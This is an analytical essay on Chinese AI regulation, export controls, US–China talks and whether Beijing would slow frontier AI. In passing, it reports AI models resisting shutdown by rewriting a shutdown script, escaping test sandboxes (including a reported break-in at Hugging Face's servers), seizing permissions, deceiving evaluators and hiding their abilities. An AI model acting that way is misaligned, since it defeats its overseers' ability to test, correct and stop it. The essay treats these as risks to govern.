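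TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is considerably more alarming. It says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will exceed their ability to predict and control it. It warns that models may seize permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators and conceal their real abilities. Its examples include models that rewrote a shutdown script to keep working, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to get a better score.

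TC260 also wants the state to act promptly against risks to human survival and to study common guidelines for catastrophic risks. It recommends that each AI agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, that a person approve high-risk operations, and that operators revoke an agent's credentials when they retire it. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026) compares these measures for agents to how companies manage staff.

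TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" in the opening paragraph of its principles, just after giving development and security equal weight. It also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A regulator that wanted to slow Chinese AI down would be unlikely to call a chip shortage a safety risk. TC260 seems to want developers to keep advancing while guarding against accidents.

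Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework isn't mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company. That could give it some force, because companies in China rarely want to disappoint the CAC. TC260 also writes technical standards, so the framework's advice may later appear in binding ones.

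### What binds and what only advises

| Measure | Date | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm rules | March 2022 | binding | registration, users' choices |
| Deep synthesis (deepfake) rules | January 2023 | binding | labels, real names |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | binding | services for the public |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | binding | AI-generated content |
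| Ethics review measures | issued April 2026 | binding | research projects |
| Opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | policy | agents' behaviour |
| Companion rules | July 2026 | binding | emotional services, minors |
| Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | advice | risks of all kinds |
| Supreme People's Court opinions | September 2026 | guidance for judges | liability, copyright, privacy |
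| Export controls on AI | October 2026 | draft, with registration already required | transfers abroad |
| Standard on agent safety | in preparation | would bind | agents' behaviour |

Most of the binding rules concern content and services. Concerns about frontier AI, such as help with cyberattacks or a loss of human control, appear mainly in the rows for policy and advice. Scott Singer said in The Star that California's AI law requires companies to plan for the possibility that a system escapes human control or causes a large number of deaths, whereas China's rules focus more on information control and data protection. Alibaba may therefore have to test its models more than OpenAI before release, but the tests mostly don't cover these dangers.

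The Interim Measures leave a large gap. For example, they don't apply to Zhipu's planned work on models that help to train their successors, as long as that work stays inside the company. To regulate it, a rule would have to cover research or internal use.

The ethics review measures are the best counterexample because they do cover research. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued them in April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministry removed that qualification. Zhipu's self-training work would therefore seem to need a review.

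How much this restrains companies depends on the reviewers. A company's own committee normally does the first review, and it is unlikely to stop a project that the founder has made the top priority. Companies can also pay an outside centre to do the review, but the same centre cannot do both reviews of one project. Two state-linked institutes are still working on standards for assessing the risks and for training reviewers. The government has created a point at which someone could stop dangerous research, but no committee is known to have stopped a frontier project.

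The planned standard on agents is a weaker counterexample because it doesn't exist yet. If the final version requires developers to prove they can interrupt an agent, China will have a binding rule on loss of control. But the standard may apply only to products on sale, and Chinese regulators often weaken drafts before finalizing them.

Chinese regulators will hold back a product that kills people, as they did with self-driving cars. In March 2025, three students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode. Regulators then slowed approvals of more autonomous systems, although carmakers had already begun preparing to mass-produce them. This is decent evidence that an accident can change policy quickly, but weaker evidence about frontier research, because the dangerous system may never be on sale.

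The state might also regulate open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the government may introduce different levels of control according to risk. So far, though, China has encouraged companies to publish their models, and a company can't take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

### Voluntary promises

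Where no rule applies, Chinese companies decide for themselves how much to do about dangerous capabilities. Sixteen companies announced safety commitments around the time DeepSeek released R1. These were similar to the commitments that companies from around the world had made in Seoul in May 2024. In February 2025, a group of universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit. According to AI Safety in China, the association describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

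The Carnegie Endowment considers the association's claim to strong government support credible. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, call its creation pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI but expect the association to face substantial challenges at home. It is a network of existing institutions and has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

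Some companies take precautions, as Z.ai did when it delayed GLM-5.3. In the autumn, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on limits that Kimi's developer had placed on cyberattacks. But *AI Safety in China* also reported that a state-affiliated think tank had tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. And in August 2026, Kimi K3 got around the sandbox in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it.

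The same think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it considered a loss of control unlikely soon. If officials share that view, it would explain why the guidance on loss of control is much more detailed than the law.

### Travel, investors and the Manus deal

The state is much less hesitant about controlling the people who build AI. In 2025 officials advised leading founders and researchers to avoid the United States, and told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek. In 2026 the Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The state has long restricted officials and the heads of state companies in this way, but rarely the staff of private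 ones. Officials choose whom to restrict more by their importance to the country than by their seniority.

InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by September the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chipmaking also needed permission to leave China, even for short trips. A researcher whose family has to stay in China is less likely to leave for good.

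The screening of DeepSeek's potential investors serves a similar purpose, since a foreign shareholder might gain access to its technology. Beijing intervened more forcefully over Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus had begun in China and moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry examined the deal, the NDRC then led a security review, and Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase. The authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation.

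China's travel restrictions on AI experts do not limit what a company may train. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* quotes Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who joked that Chinese researchers who had come home might have made "one way journeys". It also quotes Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University, who thought that China wanted to protect its existing capabilities while accelerating progress in strategic fields. The restrictions fit their reading, because a government that feared what DeepSeek was building would worry about its experiments at least as much as its employees' travel.

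The controls could still slow development by accident. Engineers who want an international career may leave before they become important enough to need permission, and founders may find it harder to sell their companies or attract foreign money. The Straits Times describes recruitment and retention as a particular risk. But Beijing appears willing to accept these risks to keep talent and technology at home.

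### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and this draft is harder to classify. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to transfer a large model's core technology abroad if the model took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. The Straits Times reports a further condition, that the model was trained on "important data", a legal term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

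The planned export curbs are the closest China has come to regulating models by their capability. The commerce ministry also gave safety reasons for them, saying it wanted to keep AI under human control and stop people from using it against critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the ministry mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

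But the thresholds apply only to exports. A company could train a model of any size and sell access to it throughout China, and foreigners could use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source technology and exempted anything already published. These rules suggest that it mainly wants to keep valuable secrets in China while companies win customers abroad. If it mainly feared misuse, it would have less reason to loosen controls on open-source technology, because open-weight models are easier to misuse than models behind an interface. ChinaTalk likewise considers the controls on frontier models mainly a way to protect intellectual property.

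The computing threshold wouldn't affect any Chinese model yet, since the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. The limit of 2 trillion parameters would affect more companies, since Kimi K3 and at least three other Chinese models exceed it and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion. Some developers might keep their models just under the limit or publish them early to escape the rule. Early publication would be bad for safety because it would leave less time for testing.

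The ministry required companies to register certain transfers immediately, while the rules were still in draft. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If other companies can register as quickly, the controls will give Beijing a lot of information about where Chinese models go but hold back few of them.

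## How has Beijing answered proposals to slow frontier AI?

When American executives called for slower development of frontier AI in September 2026, China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, and state newspapers described the calls as an attempt to hold China back. Chinese leaders acknowledge the danger. Xi Jinping has said that AI must always remain under human control, and in November a writer in the Communist Party's main theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival. But no senior official has publicly agreed to limit how fast Chinese companies develop AI. Washington doesn't seem to have asked for such a limit, and President Trump also refuses to slow down.

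### What China had agreed to before 2026

China had been discussing dangerous AI with other governments for almost three years by then.

| Date | Occasion | Risk China acknowledged | Limit China accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, with 27 other countries and the EU | serious, even catastrophic harm from the most capable models | none |
| May 2024 | talks with American officials in Geneva | AI risks that the two governments should discuss | none |
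| November 2024 | Xi's meeting with President Joe Biden in Lima | AI in nuclear command | people, not AI, decide whether to use nuclear weapons |
| July 2025 | China's Global AI Governance Action Plan | risks that need testing and assessment | none |

The understanding on nuclear weapons is the only real limit here, and it restricts what commanders may hand over to AI without limiting how capable AI may become. Both governments gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. In Geneva the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

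When Premier Li Qiang presented the 2025 plan, he also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. It launched at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, with 29 founding members, according to Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026). China wants it to be a central forum for AI governance, so Beijing is clearly willing to discuss rules, though it would rather do so in a body it helped to design.

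The plainest argument in China's official press for slowing AI came from Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In an interview printed in January 2026 by People's Daily (2026), he said it was better to slow the pace a little and make AI safe than to rush and put humanity in irreversible danger. He doubted that today's main method of teaching models human values, which relies on people's feedback, would work on superintelligence. He also wanted an efficient international body to coordinate AI governance.

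China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts in English a month later, noting that the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's own. Editors at two state newspapers evidently considered the idea of slowing down acceptable to print. But Zeng placed most of the responsibility on developed countries with advanced technology, and his interviewer, a People's Daily commentator, complained that some of them had the accelerator pressed to the floor. In May, the Party journal Qiushi printed an article by Yu Xiaohui, then head of a state research academy, repeating Xi's instruction that faster AI development was a strategic question for the country.

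### Xi on human control

At the opening of the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. His statement matters because no Chinese official has more authority, but it doesn't address how fast AI should develop. A government can do everything he called for while its companies train larger models as fast as their chips allow.

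After the passage on safety, Xi said that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint (2026), took this as a veiled attack on American chip controls, which are the main thing holding Chinese AI back.

A week later Qiushi's website published a commentary by Zhong Yan on the July incident at Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Two OpenAI models were taking a test of their hacking skills in an isolated environment. They escaped, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers, guessing that the site might have material about the test. Zhong compared them to a pupil who leaves the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

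Zhong wrote that more and more people regard a loss of control as a real risk, and cited the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance. But he insisted that refusing to develop or use AI was not the answer, and that governance should speed up alongside development. He blamed the incident partly on American policy, which he thought left too much to the market, and criticised the European Union for rules that hinder innovation. He asked the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently and add guardrails. Those companies were American in July 2026, so following his advice would have slowed China's rivals first.

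### "Pace the frontier"

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, but not to stop training. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
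2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and verifiable.

Amodei's plan includes China only at the third step. During the second, he wanted to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible, and he argued for continued chip controls because a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world. From Beijing's perspective, the plan was for the Americans to slow down a little and make sure that China stayed behind.

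Three replies came within two days, all quoted in a report carried by CNA. On Sunday the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" for shutting China out of AI governance. A China Daily editorial on Monday criticized Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had all supported a more moderate pace. It described their "coordinated play" as a way to preserve American dominance, and compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

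None of the three said whether China would slow down if the Americans did. The newspapers mainly objected to China's exclusion. China Daily wrote that a safety framework without China is "not quite global", which suggests that it does not oppose every framework. The Global Times argued that leaving China out would make a loss of control more likely. A different proposal could meet these objections, although neither newspaper offered one. Guo preferred "open and inclusive development", which implies no particular speed.

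### The state security minister's essay

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks the day after Amodei's, in a magazine run by the CAC. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* found no sign that he had timed it as a reply, and he didn't mention the calls to slow down. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, counted six principal risks. The dangers that news reports describe include:

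- "hostile forces" using deepfakes and social media bots to spread rumours and turn people against the Party;
- models that find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them, which threatens critical infrastructure;
- foreign spies using AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information;
- military threats;
- countries with the best AI using national security as a reason to withhold technology and monopolise industry standards.

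Thorbecke points out in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that human extinction isn't among these fears. Nearly all of them are about people, mostly foreigners, using AI against China. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to Chinese infrastructure. Someone with these fears would want China to have equally good models for its own defence, and Chen called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution.

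Beijing had already reacted this way when Anthropic released Mythos. Mint reports that officials were alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match the model, which Z.ai said in August it had done. In July, ChinaTalk had imagined three ways the state might handle a Chinese Mythos. Officials might let the company release it freely, give access first to ministries and trusted companies, or keep it secret inside laboratories and government offices. The state did not stop anyone from building such a model in any of these scenarios. The outcome was close to the first, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after only a short delay.

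Other officials do worry about AI acting on its own. On 1 September Wang Lihong of the CAC, the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. The third version of the CAC's safety framework, released on 14 September, discusses such behaviour at length. The security ministry and the regulator seem to emphasise different dangers, and only the regulator's concern is a natural reason to limit development.

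### Washington and Shenzhen

When Xi visited Trump in Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would keep its big lead over China. He said the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", well above the four to eight months that most evaluators measured.

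An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if the other side responds. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* notes that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon. The column suggests that companies and researchers should share information directly. In one successful case that month, Tencent's engineers quickly fixed flaws in WeChat after Calif, a security company in California, reported them. Calif had used AI tools to build an attack that exploited the flaws and could take over an account in seconds.

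The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, much as he had said in July.

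Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He said the trouble with superintelligence, his term for all AI, was that "it may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The short Chinese record mentions greater cooperation on AI but adds little else. "Guardrails" could mean a limit on training, a ban on certain military uses or a list of contacts.

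Xi had other reasons to be friendly. Washington had tightened its chip controls only days before, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes his warmth towards Trump as a way to keep that dispute from getting worse. Xi gave up nothing by making a vague promise on AI. The promise was a larger change for Trump, who had long argued that regulating AI would help China.

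### The "intelligence explosion" in Qiushi

Qiushi published its strongest warning on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The author wrote that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The phrase usually means runaway recursive self-improvement, but *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers take the journal's term, 智能爆发, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. On that reading the author may have meant only very rapid progress, but the warning about human survival is the same in either translation.

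Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers the Qiushi article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qiushi belongs to the Party's Central Committee, and officials read it to learn what the leadership thinks. Others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and jacquesthibs notes that its author didn't call for slowing down.

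Sheehan's judgement is about language, so both sides could be right. The idea wasn't new in official writing. According to an earlier expert commentary on the CAC's website, its 2025 framework was meant to guard against a loss of control that threatened human survival. In November the warning appeared in a more important publication, six months after the same journal had carried Yu's call for faster development. A real change in policy would show up elsewhere, such as in a Politburo statement or a binding rule on research inside companies. Neither had appeared by early December.

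### Why the danger seems remote

Many Chinese engineers think AI is still too weak to be so dangerous. According to a summary by Minval, Jie Cai, who studies AI safety at Tsinghua University, told The New York Times that people in the industry often ignore talk of doom because they think AI is still at a very early stage. Qian told The Wall Street Journal that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of studying how their work affects society.

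Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that worry Americans. He said that Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. If other executives agree, warnings from the frontier will do little to slow them, because they will treat not having met the risks as a reason to speed up.

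The gap between Chinese and American models is too small for this to be much comfort. Kimi K3 has already escaped a test environment, and a DeepSeek paper with Liang Wenfeng among its authors warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". If Chinese models trail by half a year, Chinese developers should encounter most of the problems American developers have within that time, and their attitude may change as they do. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, and adds that such views can shift quickly.

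A second reason is suspicion of American motives. Some people in China's technology industry and press call the warnings "fear marketing". Their suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's proposal included measures against China, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published it. But American researchers who have nothing to sell give similar warnings, and so does Zeng Yi.

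A third reason is confidence in the state. One woman told The New York Times that the Chinese authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity at once and take away people's phones. She asked how anyone could convince the Party that something living in a computer was a threat to it. Cutting the power would stop an AI confined to a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but it would be much less use against a program that had copied itself to computers abroad. Amodei fears AI agents that take over machines across the internet, and Chinese open-weight models already run on computers all over the world that Beijing can't switch off.

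Liang Fang of Concordia AI offered a cultural explanation. She said Chinese thought treats people and everything they make as part of nature, so the Western story of a creation that turns on its creator seems foreign. This may explain some of the difference in tone, but the CAC has written about AI competing with humanity for control, which is quite close to that story. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia, says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in how they rank and describe them.

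### How far a lead would stretch

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. He was struck by how many people in the AI industry told him they weren't China experts and then relied on the claim that China won't slow down.

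Amodei makes a more careful version of the second step, arguing that American companies can slow down by as much as they lead, but that Chinese projects will pull ahead if the Americans slow by more. Suppose the lead is L months, Chinese companies keep their present pace, and American companies advance at a fraction r of that pace. The lead then shrinks by 1 − r months each month, so it lasts L/(1 − r) months.

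| American pace | A 4-month lead lasts | An 8-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| three-quarters of normal | 16 months | 32 months |
| half of normal | 8 months | 16 months |
| complete stop | 4 months | 8 months |

Gentler slowdowns last longer but gain no more time. They delay American models from reaching any given level of capability by at most the length of the American lead. The measured lead is four to eight months, less than the "year or two" Amodei hopes for. Gaining that much time would require a wider lead or a slowdown in China too. If Trump's estimate of the lead were right, the Americans could gain one year but not two. The true lead may be longer than the measured one because American companies have unreleased models.

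Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is much shorter than the lead over China, and Anthropic's American competitors haven't followed, so China's reaction won't reveal much.

### Would China overtake, keep going or slow down?

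Chinese companies would most likely keep their pace at first. They compete with one another as well as with Americans, and Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Officials want AI used throughout the economy by 2030, whatever American companies do. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", and Zhipu has already raised the money for its work on self-training.

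Catching up would be easier for Chinese developers than overtaking, because until they drew level they could keep learning from existing American models. After that, they would have to find improvements themselves, with about a seventh as much compute as the Americans. They would probably slow down then, so even a long American pause might end in a near tie. A Chinese company could still take a clear lead if self-improving models needed few chips, or if Huawei solved its production problems during the pause.

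There is also some reason to think China would slow earlier. Alarm at Mythos led Beijing to push its companies harder, and other American releases probably had the same effect. If American companies stopped such releases, Chinese officials would have less cause for alarm, and the leaders who value stability might pay more attention to the dangers they already write about. But this is untested, and Beijing could instead see an American pause as a rare chance to get ahead, particularly if the chip controls stayed in place.

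China might also slow down as part of an agreement, and Thompson's third step is weakest here. Beijing has rejected one proposal, which came from American companies and under which China would stay behind. It hasn't had to answer an offer from the American government under which both countries would accept the same limits and let each other check them. It might well refuse that too, since inspectors in Chinese data centres would learn a lot about Chinese chips, but its replies in September don't show whether it would.

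### When is a lead large enough?

Qian doubts that a larger lead would make Washington willing to slow down. People there told her that tighter chip controls and measures against distillation would extend the US lead and make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. She thinks no lead will ever seem large enough, because the worry about China is psychological and rests on selective evidence. In her view, Americans hear of a Chinese plan and treat it as an achievement, or hear that a few scientists have returned to China and imagine a general exodus.

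She also notes that one way to widen the gap is to advance American AI, including through recursive self-improvement, but this is what Amodei wants to slow down. A country that must speed up before it feels safe enough to slow down may never slow down.

Amodei is right that a half-year lead allows only a half-year of delay if China keeps going, however calm people in Washington are. But Qian's argument explains why they haven't used even that half-year, and why wider chip controls alone are unlikely to change their minds.

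Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2025 how much safety rules would weaken America's position in the AI race. The main American bills required companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. He put the cost of the tests at about $25 million, roughly 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to perhaps 1%. He added another 1% for likely later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8 times.

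Alexander assumes that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. On that scale, 2% more compute is worth three to six days (log₁₀(1.02), or 0.0086, of one to two years). By contrast, he cites a calculation that freely selling advanced chips to China would have cut the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. He found it strange that some people who opposed safety rules because of China also supported those sales.

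His estimate covers testing and disclosure, so it applies to the outside evaluators Amodei wants in every company but not to a limit on the rate of progress.

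## Do the tutoring and gaming crackdowns predict restraint over dangerous AI?

The crackdown of 2020–2022 is good evidence that the Chinese state could stop a dangerous AI project, but only weak evidence that it would. Tutoring and games were easy targets because any parent could see the harm that officials complained about, the armed forces needed neither industry, and closing China's tutoring companies gave no rival country an advantage. A dangerous AI project would probably differ in all these respects.

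### Who argues from the crackdown

People tend to make this argument in passing and cite Jack Ma instead of tutoring or games. One of the fullest versions is *The AGI race between the US and China doesn't exist*, written in 2023 by the LessWrong user Eva_B. Eva_B reasoned that nobody can fully control what a large language model writes, so a powerful Chinese model would eventually break a political taboo, for instance by mentioning the Tiananmen Square massacre. The government would then block the model and punish its developer, as it had punished Ma. Chinese companies would therefore keep their models weak, and American companies would have nobody to race against.

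Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, an essay from the same spring, argued that because the Party dislikes turbulence, Beijing must be worried about a technology that could help small groups organise dissent, overwhelm censors or hack into infrastructure. It also cited Ezra Klein of The New York Times, who doubted there was a race because China's draft AI rules were so restrictive. More recently, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, David Krueger, the keynote speaker at protests for a pause in AI development, said he concentrates on America because "China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating".

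Tutoring supports the argument better than Ma does, because the leaders may have punished Ma largely for criticising regulators in a speech. Xi's government ended most of a $100 billion industry because it thought the industry was bad for children and families. An AI system that nobody could correct or switch off would threaten the Party's rule itself. If the government acted so harshly against the smaller harm, it should act at least as harshly against the larger one. That conclusion needs four premises:

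1. The state can stop an AI company.
2. It accepts large economic losses for the sake of control or social stability.
3. It would recognise dangerous frontier AI as a threat of this kind in time to act.
4. It would not decide that AI's strategic value outweighs the threat.

The crackdown bears directly on only the first two.

### Can the state stop an AI company?

The Chinese government can almost certainly stop a company if its leaders know what the company is doing. Officials have used this power on AI products several times. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Angela Zhang, 2024) describes how, by February 2023, they had forbidden Tencent and Ant to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. A few months later, officials ordered Apple to remove about a hundred chatbots from its Chinese app store.

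The regulators also have the legal authority to require tests for dangerous capabilities. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a late-2025 LessWrong post by a co-writer of a paper on Chinese AI law, notes that companies already have to filter their training data and show that their models are robust against 31 censorship risks. The post argues that the state could therefore also demand tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Its inspectors would need quite different expertise for this.

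One objection is that Chinese companies have more influence over their regulators than outsiders assume. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* reports that people on panels often ask whether these companies can resist the government at all. On a 2025 Center for Humane Technology podcast, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave an example of this influence. Tencent disliked the talk of "deepfakes", so it published reports on the benefits of "deep synthesis", and officials put Tencent's term in the title of their regulation.

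But influencing a rule while officials are drafting it is much easier than defying an order from China's senior leaders. Sheehan calls these leaders the "ultimate backstop". They have no opinion on most details of AI policy, but they can stop anything they know about and oppose.

A frontier AI project should be easier for the state to find than a tutor who teaches in a private flat, because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity. However, Beijing can't switch off the computers abroad where Moonshot does most of its training, though it could detain the company's founders. Closing a company also wouldn't remove existing copies of model weights it had already published.

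### Would it accept the losses?

Investors and workers lost a great deal in the crackdown. Fortune (2021) put the Chinese games market at $44 billion, the largest in the world and $2 billion larger than the American one. It took the limits on children's play as a sign that Beijing would sacrifice some of the industry's growth. The NZ Herald concluded that Xi and the Party were willing to "upend entire industries" to deliver what they had promised.

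The state lost much less. The tutoring ban cost it only a tiny share of its value-added tax revenue, and the limits on children's gaming cost even Tencent little. China's leaders eased the crackdown when the economy faltered in 2022, and the games regulator dropped its December 2023 draft rules after they frightened investors. Beijing seems more willing to accept losses when private investors bear them and the economy is growing.

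Even so, the financial cost is unlikely to stop Beijing from halting a dangerous AI project. Annual revenue from all Chinese AI models is roughly a tenth of what the tutoring industry was worth. The state could also halt the riskiest work at one laboratory without restricting chatbots or factory software.

The greater damage would be to investors' confidence. Sheehan says Chinese venture capital basically collapsed around 2022, and blames COVID-19, the crackdown and poor returns on earlier investments. Investors who saw the state close a leading AI laboratory might well leave the industry, as they left consumer internet companies. Beijing has accepted that kind of damage before, so the second premise is probably true.

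### Would it see the danger in time?

Officials have described the danger, for example in TC260's safety framework. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects their statements. MIRI wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that the world must regulate AI to stop it from becoming a "runaway wild horse".

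The government's 2025 emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. *Emergency response measures* takes this as a sign that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. The category alone is weak evidence for that, because the officials who wrote the plan may have been thinking of a cyberattack on the power grid or a panic started with deepfakes rather than AI out of human control.

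A general warning also doesn't help officials recognise a particular dangerous model. They need test results, and Chinese companies were producing few in late 2025. According to the same post, DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing, and none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy. An anonymous source claimed that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities in private, but the post gives a less than 20% chance that these tests were up to the best standard.

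The timing of the tutoring ban is not encouraging. Officials had tried to lighten pupils' workload since 1988, but the ban came only in 2021, a delay typical of campaign-style enforcement. Sheehan cites the one-child policy as an even slower case. China's leaders took a long time to realise how much it was damaging the economy. Since about 2015 they have encouraged people to have more children, with little success.

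A delay of years is tolerable when a harm builds up slowly and the state can still reduce it afterwards. Tutoring fees rose year by year, and officials with children at school could see the increases. The first signs that an AI model was deceiving its testers, however, would appear in a company's internal records, where few people would see them, some with reasons to keep quiet.

The leaders can move quickly once they decide to act. They stopped Ant's stock market listing less than two weeks after Ma's speech, and published the tutoring policy nine weeks after the meeting that approved it. Whether that is quick enough depends on how fast the danger grows. A commenter on *Elon talked with senior Chinese leadership about AI X-risk*, another LessWrong post, argued that governments would have time to coordinate a response if two years passed between the first sign of trouble and the point of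 no return, but that no bureaucracy could respond within two days, whatever its leaders had promised.

Zhang worries most about this premise. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* summarises her argument that China combines strict information control with industry-friendly regulation and a society-wide push to develop AI. By the time the top leaders understood the full harm, she argues, it might be too late to reverse it.

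#### Censorship as an early warning

One possible answer, from Eva_B's argument, is that if powerful models keep saying forbidden things, the censors will notice a loss of control long before it threatens anyone's life. But the prediction that models would keep saying such things has failed, because companies learned to keep their chatbots' answers acceptable to the censors.

One commenter reasonably asked why anyone who believed this argument would worry about AI at all, since people would notice every dangerous system and refuse to use it. Censors can catch a clumsy model, but one able to deceive its testers would give them the answers they wanted to hear.

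#### Confidence and other fears

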